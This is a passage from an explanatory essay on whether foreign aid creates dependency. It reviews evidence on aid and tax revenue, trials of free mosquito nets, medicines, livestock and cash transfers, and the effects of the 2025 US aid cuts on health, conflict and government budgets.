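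Ellerman cites the game in Philanthropy Daily to support his theory. But Sescon shows that whether help reduces effort depends on the kind of help. He imagines a farming family that works four hours a day on a small plot and doesn't grow quite enough to eat. Food aid that just covers the shortage doesn't change their hours, but more food lets them work only two. With a tractor and training, they work eight hours if they have more land to farm. Otherwise, they may rent out the tractor and work less.

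Economists distinguish help that substitutes for effort from help that complements it by making effort more worthwhile. The dilemma arises only with substitutes. If the recipient in Buchanan's table preferred to work more when helped, the recipient's 3 and 4 in the top row would swap, and both sides would get their best outcome without any threat. Money for the general budget can substitute for taxes, but a computer system for the tax office is more likely to be a complement, because it increases the revenue from each hour of an inspector's work.

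The game also assumes that the recipient could do more. In *The economics and politics of foreign aid and domestic revenue*, Tagem (2017) warns that low tax revenue does not show that a government isn't trying. Many poor countries have few large firms, and most of their people farm for themselves or work informally, so the government has little it can tax. A government already collecting all it can will miss any target set higher. If the donor has committed to withholding aid when that happens, people lose the clinics they need and the government still can't collect more.

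### Whether aid displaces taxes

Todd Moss, Gunilla Pettersson and Nicolas van de Walle reviewed the research on aid and African institutions in the mid-2000s. Like Deaton, they worried about accountability, and they thought heavy aid could also give governments less reason to build effective institutions, including tax offices. This resembles a common explanation of why some oil-rich states serve their people badly, since oil also provides money without taxation. The argument is plausible, but it is much harder to show that aid actually has this effect.

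Some early comparisons between countries supported the concern. In 2004 Sanjeev Gupta and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund found that grants were associated with lower government revenue and loans with higher revenue. This fits the theory, because a government will need taxes to repay a loan.

However, aid often goes to countries that are already having trouble raising money. Suppose aid has no effect on taxes, and donors give more to countries that collect less tax, to make up the shortfall. One country collects taxes worth 20% of its national income and gets aid worth 2%. Another, after a war, collects 10% and gets 12%. The second country gets ten percentage points more aid and collects ten points less tax, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that every extra dollar of aid displaced a dollar of tax.

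The bias can also run the other way. If donors reward governments that reform their tax systems, aid and taxes will rise together even if the aid did nothing to raise taxes. Economists try to avoid both biases by finding something that changes how much aid a country gets but could affect its taxes only through the aid. Such things are rare, and a poor choice can produce a misleading answer.

Some early studies tried to reduce the problem by comparing taxes with the previous year's aid, but one year is a very short delay because tax offices change slowly. When Paul Clist and Oliver Morrissey allowed for longer delays in 2011, the negative relationship between aid and taxes did not hold up, and for the years after 1985 they found a small positive one.

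Another problem was that several of the early studies used total government revenue, which includes income from oil and minerals, so a fall in the oil price would look like a fall in tax effort. Tagem used a dataset that separates out natural resource revenue, and left technical assistance out of his main measure of aid because much of it pays for advisers and never reaches the government's budget. He followed 84 developing countries from 1980 to 2013, estimated the relationship separately in each country before averaging, and allowed for world events, such as a financial crisis, affecting some countries more than others.

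Over the long run, countries' taxes tended to rise with aid, including grants. When aid and taxes departed from this long-run relationship, taxes later adjusted and aid did not, which Tagem takes as evidence that aid affects taxes and not the reverse. This is a statistical test of timing, so it is much weaker evidence than an experiment. A new government serious about development might attract aid first and raise more tax later, without the aid causing the increase.

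Tagem suggests several reasons why aid might increase taxes. Donors pay for training and new tax administrations, and they sometimes make revenue targets a condition of support. In countries that had met such targets in International Monetary Fund programmes, aid and taxes were positively related over the long run. Aid is also less convenient for governments than critics tend to assume, because ministers have to report to donors as well as to their own people, attend meetings with many agencies and give up some control over policy. Some may therefore prefer to raise taxes, even though taxes are unpopular.

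The Center for Global Development disagrees with Tagem's result and calls the overall relationship "if anything, slightly negative". But its source is a 2014 article by Gupta and three other economists, which retests Gupta's finding from ten years earlier that aid displaced tax revenue. Tagem criticises the methods of an earlier version of that article. Studies of single countries, including Ghana, Ethiopia and Uganda, have typically found that aid was associated with higher tax revenue.

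Together, these studies make it unlikely that aid greatly reduces taxes in the average recipient country. They are weaker evidence that aid increases taxes. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average, since one government may use aid to modernise its tax office while another uses it to put off an unpopular tax.

### When foreign projects make the state look weak

Aid may also change how people see their government. According to a theory sometimes called the fiscal contract, people accept taxes because they expect services in return. If foreigners provide those services, people may take the help as a sign that their own government can't.

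Belmonte, Bove and Di Salvatore (2025), in *Bad signals?*, tested this using 88,816 interviews from the Afrobarometer, a public opinion survey, in 30 countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 2005 and 2013. Interviewers asked people how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the tax authorities always have the right to make people pay taxes. The average answer was 3.70. The paper used these answers to measure willingness to pay taxes, which economists call "tax morale".

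The three researchers compared people in regions where a World Bank project had started in the previous six months with people in regions where none had. They controlled for lasting differences between regions and for countrywide changes. Because the projects had barely begun, people were reacting to the arrival of foreign help rather than to how well it worked.

| Projects that had just started | Change in tax morale (5-point scale) |
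|---|---|
| All aid projects | 0.00 |
| Public services, with the government taking part | −0.05 |
| Public services, without the government | −0.41 |
| Building up state institutions only | −0.06 |

Only the fall of 0.41 was statistically significant. It is about 35% of a standard deviation, and would result if 41 of every 100 people moved one step down the scale. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.14 to 0.68. The estimate of zero for aid as a whole agrees with earlier studies, which generally found that aid did not damage people's view of the state.

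The fall was mostly among people who lived in places with good public services and thought officials were less corrupt. People who had never expected much from the state learned nothing new about it when a foreign body built a clinic. If this explanation is right, bypassing the government does the most damage where the government was doing a reasonable job.

Donors might have chosen regions where confidence in the state was already falling, so Belmonte and colleagues ran a second test. Eight projects happened to start while interviewers were working in the area, which let the researchers compare people interviewed just before the start with people interviewed just after. Tax morale again fell by about 35% of a standard deviation when services were provided without the state, and trust in local government fell too.

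This comparison is a better guide to cause and effect, but only two of the eight projects bypassed the government, one in Tanzania and one in Uganda. Anything else that happened in either place that week could have affected the answers. The researchers also classified projects by sector and theme, which may not show how far the government was involved. The Ugandan project was classified as bypassing the government, but its title, "Environmental Management and Capacity Building", suggests the government may have had a role.

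Even if the effect is real, the survey measured an attitude within six months of a project's start, not the taxes people paid. Governments in poor countries collect much of their revenue at ports and from large firms, so the goodwill of ordinary people matters less. This may be why aid can have a clear effect on attitudes but little or no effect on national tax revenue.

The study leaves donors with an awkward choice. They often bypass a government because they think, perhaps rightly, that it will waste or steal the money. But working through the government seems to avoid the damage to tax morale, perhaps because people see their own state delivering the service. Politicians also claim credit for foreign projects they had nothing to do with, which may protect the state's reputation even when the state does not deserve it.

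### Taiwan

Some countries have received a lot of aid and then stopped needing it. The United States gave Taiwan large amounts of economic aid from 1951 to 1965. Taiwan's economy kept growing very quickly after the aid ended, and its government now gives aid to other countries.

Taiwan shows that a government can receive heavy aid for more than a decade without becoming dependent, but not that the aid caused the growth. Taiwan also had railways, irrigation and schools from Japanese rule, had carried out a successful land reform, and could sell its goods to the United States. Its rulers feared an attack from mainland China, which gave them a strong reason to build the economy with or without American money.

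Judging aid by countries chosen for their success is also misleading. In a 1966 article quoted by the Center for Global Development, the economists Hollis Chenery and Alan Strout named Greece, Israel, Taiwan and the Philippines as striking examples of what aid could achieve. The Philippines then grew far more slowly than Taiwan, and its income per person is now a small fraction of Taiwan's.

Taiwan is weak evidence in favour of a binding commitment. The United States announced in 1964 that economic aid would end the following year, which gave Taiwan's government good reason to prepare. But the Americans ended the aid largely because Taiwan was already doing well, so the deadline was at least as much a result of Taiwan's success as a cause of it. American military aid also continued after 1965, which freed money the government would otherwise have needed for defence.

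## Free mosquito nets, livestock and cash for poor households

Economists can rarely assign aid to governments by lottery, but they can assign gifts to clinics, villages and families that way. They have done so with mosquito nets, medicines, farm animals and money to test whether gifts leave poor people less willing to pay, work or save for themselves.

### Whether people waste free nets

Sachs and Easterly, who disagreed about aid in general, also disagreed about mosquito nets. Nets treated with insecticide reduce child deaths by at least 20% in the parts of Africa where malaria kills the most young children. Sachs wanted to give the nets away. Easterly and some charities preferred to charge a small price, because people who get a free net might leave it in its bag or use it for fishing.

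Charging for mosquito nets could make the people who get them more likely to use them, for two reasons. A price could put off people who don't want a net enough to hang it up, and it could make buyers feel they should get their money's worth. Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, tested both ideas at prenatal clinics in Kenya. They randomly set the price at which each of 16 clinics offered nets to pregnant women, and used four other clinics for comparison. The highest price, 60 cents, covered only a tenth of the cost.

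| Price of a net | Women who took one |
|---|---|
| Free | 99% |
| $0.15 | 92% |
| $0.30 | 82% |
| $0.60 | 41% |

A few months later, researchers visited some of the women at home, without having told them or the clinic staff, to see whether the net was hanging. Women who had paid were no more likely to be using their nets than women who had got them free, and over 90% of both groups still had them. Charging 60 cents therefore mainly reduced the number of women who had nets. At clinics that charged this price, the share of all women using a net was about 55 percentage points lower than at the free clinics.

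Cohen and Dupas also held a surprise lottery for women who had agreed to pay the clinic's price. Some won a discount, and a few got the net free. There was no clear sign that paying more made women more likely to use the net. Charging didn't direct nets to the women who needed them most either. Anaemia is a common result of repeated malaria, and buyers were no more anaemic than the average patient.

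So few women bought nets at 60 cents that the estimate of how many buyers used them is imprecise. Kenyans had also seen nets advertised for years and knew roughly what they cost in shops. People might treat an unfamiliar free product differently if they took the low price as a sign of poor quality.

### Paying for the next net

A family that uses a free net may still refuse to buy another when it wears out, because they have come to think of zero as the right price, which economists call anchoring, or because they are waiting for the next giveaway. But they may also learn from using the net that one is worth paying for.

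In *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, Dupas (2014) tested which effect is stronger. She gave 1,120 Kenyan households vouchers for a new kind of net that was more comfortable and lasted longer than those in local shops. A lottery set each household's price, from nothing to $3.80, or about two days' wages for farm work. A year later, households in four of the six areas got a second voucher, this time with a price of $2.30 for everyone.

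In the second round, about 14% of the households that had faced a higher price the first time bought a net. The share was about seven percentage points higher among those that had been offered one for 75 cents or less. This difference is only marginally significant, so it could be chance, but the results rule out a large fall. Most households with cheap vouchers already had a new net that would last four or five years, so buying again meant paying more than a day's wages for a second one.

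Dupas used a model to separate what people learned from any anchoring. In simplified form, a household buys a net when

benefit it expects > 0.0219 × price + penalty for paying more than last time,

with prices in Kenyan shillings, at 65 to the dollar. The model also allows for random differences between households. Before anyone had tried the net, the expected benefit was 2.423. A year's experience added 1.005, an increase of 41%. Dividing 1.005 by 0.0219 gives 46, so experience raised what a household would pay by about 46 shillings, or 70 cents.

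The estimated penalty was 0.0024 for each shilling above the earlier price, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even if the penalty is real, it would be only 0.36 for a household that went from a free net to one costing 150 shillings, about a third of what the household gained from experience. The estimate of learning is uncertain because Dupas had to assume that a second net is worth 85% as much as the first. If it is worth just as much, people learned considerably less.

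Households were somewhat less likely to buy a net in the second round if many of their neighbours had received vouchers for cheap nets. Dupas suggests that the neighbours' nets had reduced malaria in the area, so households had less reason to buy one. The estimate is imprecise, but it shows why falling sales are a poor measure of dependence, since sales could also fall because a programme had succeeded in reducing malaria.

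Free nets might also lead people to expect other things to be free. Five months after the first vouchers, Dupas offered some households a water disinfectant at half price. Those that had been offered a free net bought the disinfectant at least as often as the others.

### Free medicines in Uganda

Other free products have reduced later sales. *Short-term subsidies and seller type* (Fischer, Karlan and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in 120 villages in Gulu District, northern Uganda, where many charities had handed out health products after a long insurgency. Marketers went door to door and offered each household one of three medicines, which they gave away in half the villages and sold in the other half. About ten weeks later, a different company offered the medicines for sale in all the villages.

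The researchers chose medicines so that people would learn different things from trying them. Nearly everyone already knew the painkiller. The deworming drug has unpleasant side effects, so trying it might put people off. The treatment for childhood diarrhoea included zinc, which works well but few people knew about.

| Medicine | What people might learn from trying it | Change in share buying later, after a free round instead of a sale |
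|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | Very little | −9.1 points |
| Deworming drug | That it has side effects | −12.0 points |
| Diarrhoea treatment | That it works | −5.3 points (not significant) |

The order fits the idea that anchoring lowers demand for everything, while learning makes the fall larger or smaller. But the differences between the three medicines could easily be chance, so the experiment only weakly supports the part about learning.

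Leftover medicine doesn't explain why people bought less, because households in the free villages had no more of the painkiller or the deworming drug left than those in the sale villages. Among people who didn't buy, 10.4% in the free villages gave as a reason that they or someone they knew had previously got the medicine free, compared with 2.2% in the sale villages. In another survey, households in the free villages were 13 percentage points more likely to expect free health products in future. This is an expectation of rescue, although it was also a reasonable expectation in Gulu.

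The experiment has two serious weaknesses. The marketers tried only once in each round to find a household, as a real company would, and reached about half of the original 5,667 households both times. If everyone they missed counts as not buying, the fall is statistically significant only for the three medicines combined. Fischer and colleagues also had no records of what people bought elsewhere. Someone who liked the free medicine might have bought more from a shop, and the researchers would have counted that as a lost sale.

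If the fall is real, differences between the products probably explain much of the contrast with Kenya. People who tried the new net found it better than they expected, while people given a free painkiller learned almost nothing from it. Dupas's vouchers also showed the full retail price, so families could see they were getting a discount. Dupas expects free samples to backfire for some products. For example, one free bottle of water disinfectant lasts about a month, which is long enough for people to notice the chlorine taste but too short for them to learn that it prevents diarrhoea.

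Even in Uganda, the free round got medicine into many more homes than the number of buyers lost later. In villages where a company did the first round, giving away the diarrhoea treatment instead of selling it reached about 70 more households in every 100, and about 5 fewer in 100 bought later. For the deworming drug, the gain was 46 and the loss was 12, so that loss would have to recur in about three more rounds of sales to cancel the gain.

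### An animal, a stipend and two years of visits

Livestock are a harder test than nets of whether gifts make people passive, because animals need daily work, while a family can benefit from a net without much effort. BRAC, a large Bangladeshi charity, designed a "graduation" programme for the poorest families in a village. Villagers first rank households by wealth, and staff visit the poorest to check. Each chosen family picks an animal or other asset from a list and also gets training, a stipend for some months, regular visits from a field officer and, in most places, a savings account and health education. The support ends after about two years.

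Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2015), in *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor*, tested this approach in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. They randomly offered the programme to some of 10,495 eligible households and compared them with the rest. The table shows how much better the households offered the programme did.

| Outcome | When the programme ended | A year later |
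|---|---|---|
| Work per adult per day | 17.5 minutes more | 11.2 minutes more |
| Revenue from livestock | 42% more | 38% more |
| Savings | 156% more | 96% more |
| Mental health | 0.10 standard deviations better | 0.07 better |
| Women's say and physical health | Slightly better | No clear difference |

Adults who were offered the programme worked more. The extra 17.5 minutes were an increase of about 10%, so adults in the comparison group worked less than three hours a day on the activities the survey counted. They apparently had time to work but little worthwhile work to do. An animal, like the tractor in Sescon's farming example, makes an extra hour of work pay better, so there is no reason to expect the Samaritan's dilemma here.

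The families also kept most of what they had gained. They had more assets than the comparison group, but the difference was smaller than the value of the animals they had received, so they must have sold or eaten some of the animals or lost some of their value. The difference barely changed between the end of the programme and a year later, when visits and payments had stopped.

The gains were small in absolute terms. When the programme ended, people in these families each consumed about $4.55 more a month than the comparison group's average of $78.80, in dollars adjusted for local prices. Most of them were still very poor, so the name "graduation" overstates what the programme achieved.

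Whether the programme was worth its cost depends on how long the gains last. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that the benefits exceeded the costs in five of the six countries. On average, the programme cost about as much as a family had consumed in a year, and it raised consumption by 5% to 6%. At that rate, the extra consumption would take about 17 years to match the cost, even if later years count as much as earlier ones. The trial followed families for only one year after the help ended.

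### Just below and just above the line

In *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2021) followed 6,000 households in Bangladesh for 11 years, before and after a randomized programme gave very poor families cows. They wanted to know whether people stay poor because they lack ability or motivation, or because they lack the wealth to take up better work.

Families whose assets were above a certain threshold after the gift went on acquiring more, and moved from casual farm labour or domestic service to running small livestock businesses. Families still below the threshold slid back into poverty, although they had received the same kind of help.

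An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a family earns $300 a year from casual work and needs $400 to live. Its animals and tools bring in 20% of their value each year. If the family owns assets worth A, what it can save in a year is

300 + 0.2A − 400 = 0.2A − 100.

In this model, a family with exactly $500 of assets stays at $500. A family with more can save and buy more assets, which raises its income the next year. A family with less has to sell some of its assets to buy food, which lowers its income. In both cases, the gap between the family's assets and $500 grows by 20% a year.

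Now take three families that each own $450 of assets. The first gets nothing, the second gets $40, and the third gets $60.

| Years later | No gift | Gift of $40 | Gift of $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $450 | $490 | $510 |
| 1 | $440 | $488 | $512 |
| 5 | $376 | $475 | $525 |
| 11 | $128 | $426 | $574 |

The second and third families start only $20 apart and may be equally hard-working. After 11 years, the second is poorer than before it received help, while the third is still getting richer. The second family's gift was $10 too small, but a visitor might conclude that the family had wasted it.

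A donor could also give a family with $450 just enough each year, $10, to keep it from selling anything. The family would stay at $450 and need another $10 every year. It would in a sense be dependent, but a single gift of $60 would have ended the need. In this example, small, repeated gifts cause more dependence than one large gift.

Real families also face limits that this arithmetic leaves out. A family can't buy half a cow, and price changes or illness can push it back below the line. Its assets also wouldn't keep growing at the same rate forever.

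The Bangladeshi evidence has a weakness too. A lottery decided where families received cows, but it did not decide what they already owned, and small differences in those assets determined who ended up above the threshold. A family that started with slightly more may also have been slightly more capable. Balboni and colleagues tried to address this by modelling how people choose their work. They estimated that almost all the families had been doing less productive work than they could have with more wealth, and that the gains from correcting this would far exceed the programme's costs.

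If they are right, many donors give too little at a time. According to Parry's London School of Economics article *Why do people stay poor*, development policymakers still tend to favour small loans and help with day-to-day spending.

### Cash and work

Cash is the gift most likely to raise fears that people will work less, because it can replace earnings. In 2017 Abhijit Banerjee and three other economists reanalysed seven randomized trials of government cash programmes in six developing countries and found no systematic evidence that the money made adults work less. Most of these programmes paid modest amounts and set conditions, such as sending children to school, so the review provides little evidence about large payments with no conditions.

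A long experiment in rural Kenya comes closer to testing that. The charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in some villages about 75 cents a day for 12 years. In other villages it paid the same daily amount for only two years, or gave roughly the two-year total at once. Results published in 2023 showed that after about two years of payments, recipients were not working less overall. They had moved from working for wages to working for themselves.

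People promised an income for 12 years and people given a lump sum both started more businesses than people who knew their payments would stop after two years, even though the 12-year group had the most reason to relax. Many in the 12-year group pooled their payments in savings clubs, where members take turns receiving the whole pot, so they got lump sums too. A long commitment may therefore encourage people to take risks, much as Shannon's preschoolers seemed more willing to try a hard puzzle when they could count on help. But these are early results, and 75 cents a day is too little for most people to stop working.

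In rich countries, cash has sometimes reduced work a little. In a trial in Texas and Illinois, 1,000 adults on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The $1,000 group worked one to two hours a week less on average, and a smaller share of them had jobs. They spent much of the extra time on leisure.

The payments in the American trial were much larger, which may explain part of the difference. Poor Kenyans also find it hard to borrow, so money may let them start a business they already wanted to run. Americans with jobs can more easily use the money in place of wages. But people who take an afternoon off because they can afford to haven't necessarily become less self-reliant. To find out, researchers would need to see whether recipients could earn as much as similar people after the payments ended.

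### Size, timing, training and choice

The graduation trial could not show which parts of the programme mattered, because nearly all the families got all of them. The exception was Ghana, where some families received only animals and others only a savings account. In a later analysis, Banerjee and four colleagues found that neither had effects similar to those of the full programme. This suggests that an animal alone may not be enough, even for people who are willing to look after it.

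The stipend is a likely reason. Some animals, such as cows, take a long time to bring in money, and a hungry family may have to sell or eat one before then. The programme therefore paid for food for 4 to 13 months in most countries. Ellerman distrusts this kind of continuing help, but the stipend had an end date and was meant to protect the asset whose income would later replace it.

The training and visits may have mattered too. Field officers taught families to feed and vaccinate their animals, encouraged them, and checked that they did the necessary work. They visited weekly in most countries but only every six weeks in Peru, where villages were hard to reach. Families in Peru still had higher incomes and consumption than the comparison group. Weekly visits may therefore be unnecessary, although Peru also differed from the other countries in many ways.

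Families could choose their animal or trade, but only from a list the organisations drew up, often with advice from local experts on what would sell. This partly matches the indirect help that Ellerman recommends. The trial didn't compare families that chose with families that were assigned an animal or trade, so it can't show whether choice made the gains last. Families could also refuse, and in India only 52% of those selected took part. Some thought the charity wanted to convert them to Christianity, and some wives feared that their husbands would mismanage the animal and embarrass them in front of the village.

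In Ethiopia, where the government prohibited unconditional gifts to the poor, families had to save as much as the animals they were given were worth before they could withdraw any savings. Families could keep the animals even if they missed the target, but all except 15 of the 458 reached it. They also kept the savings, so the rule gave them a stake without making them pay for the help.

The gains that lasted best, such as livestock revenue and food, were tied to something the family still owned, since an animal can keep producing income after the helper leaves. Women's greater say in household decisions disappeared within a year of the programme's end. Owning an animal does not change who decides how to spend the income, and women's say may have depended on the field officer's visits or on husbands' willingness to go along with the programme while it lasted.

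## The aid cuts of 2025

BRAC's graduation programme stops supporting each family after about two years, and its staff plan for that date from the start. The United States gave no notice when it halted most of its foreign aid in January 2025. Other large donors also cut their budgets, some over several years. These cuts show what can happen when donors withdraw help from countries that rely on it, and offer some evidence on whether a slower withdrawal does less harm.

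### What the donors cut

On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Donald Trump paused American development aid for 90 days. *One Year Later* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that HIV clinics across sub-Saharan Africa were ordered to stop work and closed within days because they couldn't pay their staff. Six weeks later, the administration announced that it was cancelling 83% of the programmes of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the main American aid agency. *U.S. Foreign Assistance* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) puts the cut at around $13 billion. Nearly all of USAID's 10,000 staff lost their jobs, as did up to 280,000 contract workers.

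The 83% figure overstates how much money was lost, partly because officials later reopened some programmes. Davide Rasella, a health researcher who has modelled the cuts, said that new estimates put the reduction below 40% (Miolene, 2026, *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end*).

Total foreign aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, and allAfrica (2026) reports a forecast of a further 5.8% drop in 2026. Bilateral aid, which donor governments give directly, fell more in sub-Saharan Africa, by about 26% in 2025, according to an early International Monetary Fund estimate in *Aid Is Falling Fast. What Can African Countries Do?* (Aoyagi, 2026). In 2024, aid was worth 3% of the region's GDP on average, and often 6% or more in its poorest and most fragile countries. Britain is phasing in its cuts, and Semafor reports that some countries, including Malawi,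 will lose more than 90% of their British aid by 2029.

Trump ordered the pause to check whether programmes were efficient and fitted American policy. Eight months later, in its *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025), the State Department complained of "a culture of dependency among recipient countries". It blamed the aid system more than the recipients, saying that charities had often promised to hand programmes over to local governments but had incentives to keep themselves going. If that is right, it is a good reason to hand programmes over, but not to cancel them without warning, because a health ministry can't learn to run a clinic that has closed.

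### Observed harm and modelled deaths

Researchers and reporters have documented some of the harm directly. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* reports that PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, supported treatment for an estimated 20.6 million people when the pause began. Luke and Konah (2026) reviewed 21 studies and reports in *Impact of PEPFAR Funding Cuts on HIV Programme Performance and Outcomes* and found that South Africa had lost more than 8,000 PEPFAR-supported health workers. Think Global Health describes patients in Uganda and Tanzania skipping or rationing their medicine. The Center for Global Development (2025) cites evidence of more deaths from malnutrition in northern Nigeria and Somalia, and from malaria in northern Cameroon. In Yemen, American cuts ended food aid for 2.4 million people.

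Nobody has counted the deaths across all the affected countries, so every total comes from a model. The Center's model divides the money cut by the cost of saving a life. The Center uses earlier research to estimate that cost at $3,457 for health aid and $17,837 for humanitarian and food aid. The table shows the estimated deaths for 2025, using different earlier years' spending as the baseline.

| Baseline | Cut in health aid | Cut in humanitarian aid | Implied deaths |
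|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | About 510,000 |
| 2024 | $3.1 billion | $1.9 billion | About 1,010,000 |

The total cut is similar in both rows, but estimated deaths are twice as high in the second because more of the cut fell on health aid, which saves about five times as many lives per dollar in this model. The Center also estimates, based on new spending commitments, which fell further, that there will be 670,000 to 1.6 million deaths a year if commitments don't recover.

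These numbers could be too high, because they are based on the assumptions that each dollar cut was doing as much good as the average dollar and that nobody replaced the money. Officials tried to spare some life-saving programmes, so the dollars cut may have been doing less good than average. The numbers could also be too low, because some of the money still being spent went on closing USAID rather than on saving lives. The Center's researchers call any such estimate guesswork until better data are available.

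The best-known longer forecast comes from *The Impact of Two Decades of Humanitarian and Development Assistance*, which Ferreira da Silva, Anderle and colleagues published in *The Lancet Global Health* in February 2026. They studied 93 low- and middle-income countries from 2002 to 2021. They compared each country's death rates in years when it received more aid with those in years when it received less, and adjusted for income, armed conflict, health spending and other factors. Compared with aid below $12.36 a person each year, aid of at least $50.40 was associated with 23% lower death rates and 39% fewer deaths among children under five.

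They then used these relationships to project deaths up to 2030, compared with keeping aid at its 2023 level.

| Scenario | Assumed aid | Extra deaths by 2030 | Of these, children under five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Falls 15.8% in 2025, then 10.6% every year | 9.4 million (6.2 to 12.6 million) | 2.5 million |
| Severe | Falls 15.8% in 2025, then stays in the lowest band, below about $12.36 a person | 22.6 million (16.3 to 29.3 million) | 5.4 million |

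Even in the "mild" scenario, aid would fall by 2030 to about 48% of its 2024 level (0.842 × 0.894⁵). So far, aid is close to this path. The 23.1% fall in 2025 and the forecast 5.8% fall in 2026 would together leave it about 28% below 2024, compared with 25% in the scenario. The comparison is rough because the study counts only the kinds of aid most likely to affect health. The severe scenario, in which aid collapses in 2026, looks much less likely. Kenny and Collinson report that Congress has budgeted for a programme that keeps much of its 2024 scale.

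The projection also assumes that losing aid raises death rates by as much as gaining it lowered them. The rise could be smaller, because nurses whom donors trained still have their skills and wells still give water. It could also be larger, because an abrupt halt can break supply chains that a country would have kept if aid had never arrived. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that something other than aid could explain part of the link between aid and mortality.

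A researcher at the Center for Global Development judged in the 2026 article *The Washington Post's Optimistic Read on Aid Cuts Doesn't Hold Up* that the predicted losses of hundreds of thousands or millions of lives had most likely not happened yet. Supplies of HIV medicine had mostly recovered and vaccination had held up, but the picture for malaria and humanitarian aid was much less clear. Another researcher there still thought, in *US Aid Cuts Fueled Conflict in Africa*, that the cuts had probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. Both accept that many people have died, but they disagree about how many.

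Some of the measures that kept the toll down can't last. Clinics used up stocks of medicine, staff worked without pay, and hungry families sold their belongings. Selling assets to buy food can leave people poorer for years, as in the earlier example of families just below an asset threshold.

### Violence in 870 regions

The evidence on violence is better because researchers can use reports of actual events. For a paper in *Science*, Dominic Rohner, Austin Wright and their colleagues compared African regions that had relied heavily on USAID with regions that had relied on it less, using data on 870 regions from March 2024 to November 2025. Conflict followed similar trends in both groups during the 11 months before the shutdown. Afterwards, the more dependent regions had about 12.3% more conflict events, 7.3% more battles and 6.8% more protests and riots, according to Harris Public Policy's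 *Sudden USAID cuts fueled rising conflict across Africa, new study finds* (2026). The effect was smaller in countries whose institutions place stronger limits on their rulers.

Other studies also found that conflict increased. The Center for Global Development extended an analysis by three Australian economists and found about 5% more conflict events and 5% more deaths from fighting, or roughly 1,000 additional deaths in 2025. It found much the same when it compared only regions within the same country, so a national election or coup can't explain the result. A preregistered analysis in *Aid shocks and political conflict* (Graham, 2026) also found a substantial increase. The size of the effect varies, perhaps because the studies measure dependence on aid in different ways.

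Withdrawing aid could in theory reduce violence, since it leaves armed groups less to fight over. But it also destroys jobs, and people without wages have less to lose by joining an armed group. In Defense One's *USAID's abrupt shutdown increased violence in Africa, study shows*, Wright said that the sudden shock shut down local economies and wiped out wages. He and his co-authors think the abruptness may have mattered more than the loss of aid.

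This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. All the regions lost American aid abruptly, so the study couldn't compare them with regions that lost it slowly. The results show that a sudden halt increased violence, but a gradual one might have increased it less, later or not at all.

### Whether governments replaced the money

If governments did little because donors paid, they should have done more once the donors stopped. The Center for Global Development's *Aid Cuts Are Not Leading to Reforms in Sub-Saharan Africa* reviewed the budgets of 18 countries that had relied on American aid. Most budgets came out around June 2025, after the cancellations. Twelve governments mentioned the loss of aid, but only Tanzania and Sierra Leone proposed raising revenue to replace it. None moved money from less important areas to protect health.

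Responses elsewhere varied widely, as the Center's other work and Think Global Health report.

| Country | Response |
|---|---|
| Tanzania | Raised taxes on alcohol, imported vehicles, telecommunications, gaming, and rail and air tickets |
| Sierra Leone | Promised to broaden the tax base, without naming measures |
| South Africa | Pledged more money for HIV treatment |
| Nigeria | Added $200 million to its health budget, after losing perhaps $500 million in American health aid |
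| Ethiopia | Approached Arab donors and paid a larger share of a family-planning programme |
| Kenya | Looked for $230 million to sustain services, which a senior member of parliament said it did not have |
| Niger | Gave priority to military spending as instability grew |

Ghana also removed the cap on how much of an earmarked tax could go to its national health insurance fund, which gave the health system more money. In August 2025 its president, John Mahama, hosted a summit on "health sovereignty". Ethiopia, by contrast, approached new donors, which may just replace one helper with another.

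*How African Governments Responded to the 2025 Aid Shock*, a wider review by Biniam Bedasso for the Center for Global Development, found a similar pattern. Bedasso collected 442 government statements and actions from all 54 African countries. He scored each one by multiplying how directly it concerned the cuts (0 to 2) by how strong it was (1 for words, 3 for new money), then subtracted each country's score for 2024. South Africa scored highest, and most countries that depended heavily on aid scored low. The method favours countries whose governments and newspapers publish more online, though comparing each country with its own previous year reduces this bias.

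The International Monetary Fund's surveys of 28 African countries found governments responding somewhat more than the Center's budget review did, perhaps because the review missed changes made during the year. Some governments were letting programmes lapse, but many were shifting money within their budgets, often by cutting public investment. Others were borrowing more or trying to collect more tax. Even so, cutting investment to pay for clinics protects current patients at the expense of the country's future income.

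This muted response doesn't show that aid had never caused dependence. A government that had simply been letting donors pay should have been able to take over the payments. One that had lost practice at running health services, or had never learned to run them, would have struggled, and so would one that was too poor. The weak response in the most dependent countries fits both of the last two explanations, and budget figures aren't enough to distinguish them. Some governments may also have waited because they expected the money to come back, which was reasonable, since some of it did.

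### The claim that the shock forced reform

*The Washington Post* defended the cuts in an editorial that also ran as *U.S. cutting aid to Africa leads to changes* (2026). It accepted that the cuts had done real harm, but argued that too many governments had planned their budgets around constant foreign money. It noted that sub-Saharan Africa's economy still grew by 4.1% in 2025, and credited the cuts with forcing governments to reform. Its examples included digital tax collection in Uganda, Kenya, Rwanda and Nigeria, and the removal of fuel subsidies in Kenya, Nigeria, Angola and Ethiopia.

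The Center's reply is convincing about most of these examples. Nigeria ended its fuel subsidy in 2023, and Angola has been removing its own since that year, so neither decision can have been a response to cuts in 2025. Kenya seems to have temporarily brought fuel subsidies back. None of the sources the editors linked to named the aid cuts as a reason for reform. USAID had been paying to modernise tax systems in the region, and the cuts ended that programme too.

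Economic growth is also a poor test. American aid to the region fell by at most about $9 billion, or 0.5% of the region's income, and most of that aid paid for health care and emergency relief, which have little effect on growth within a year.

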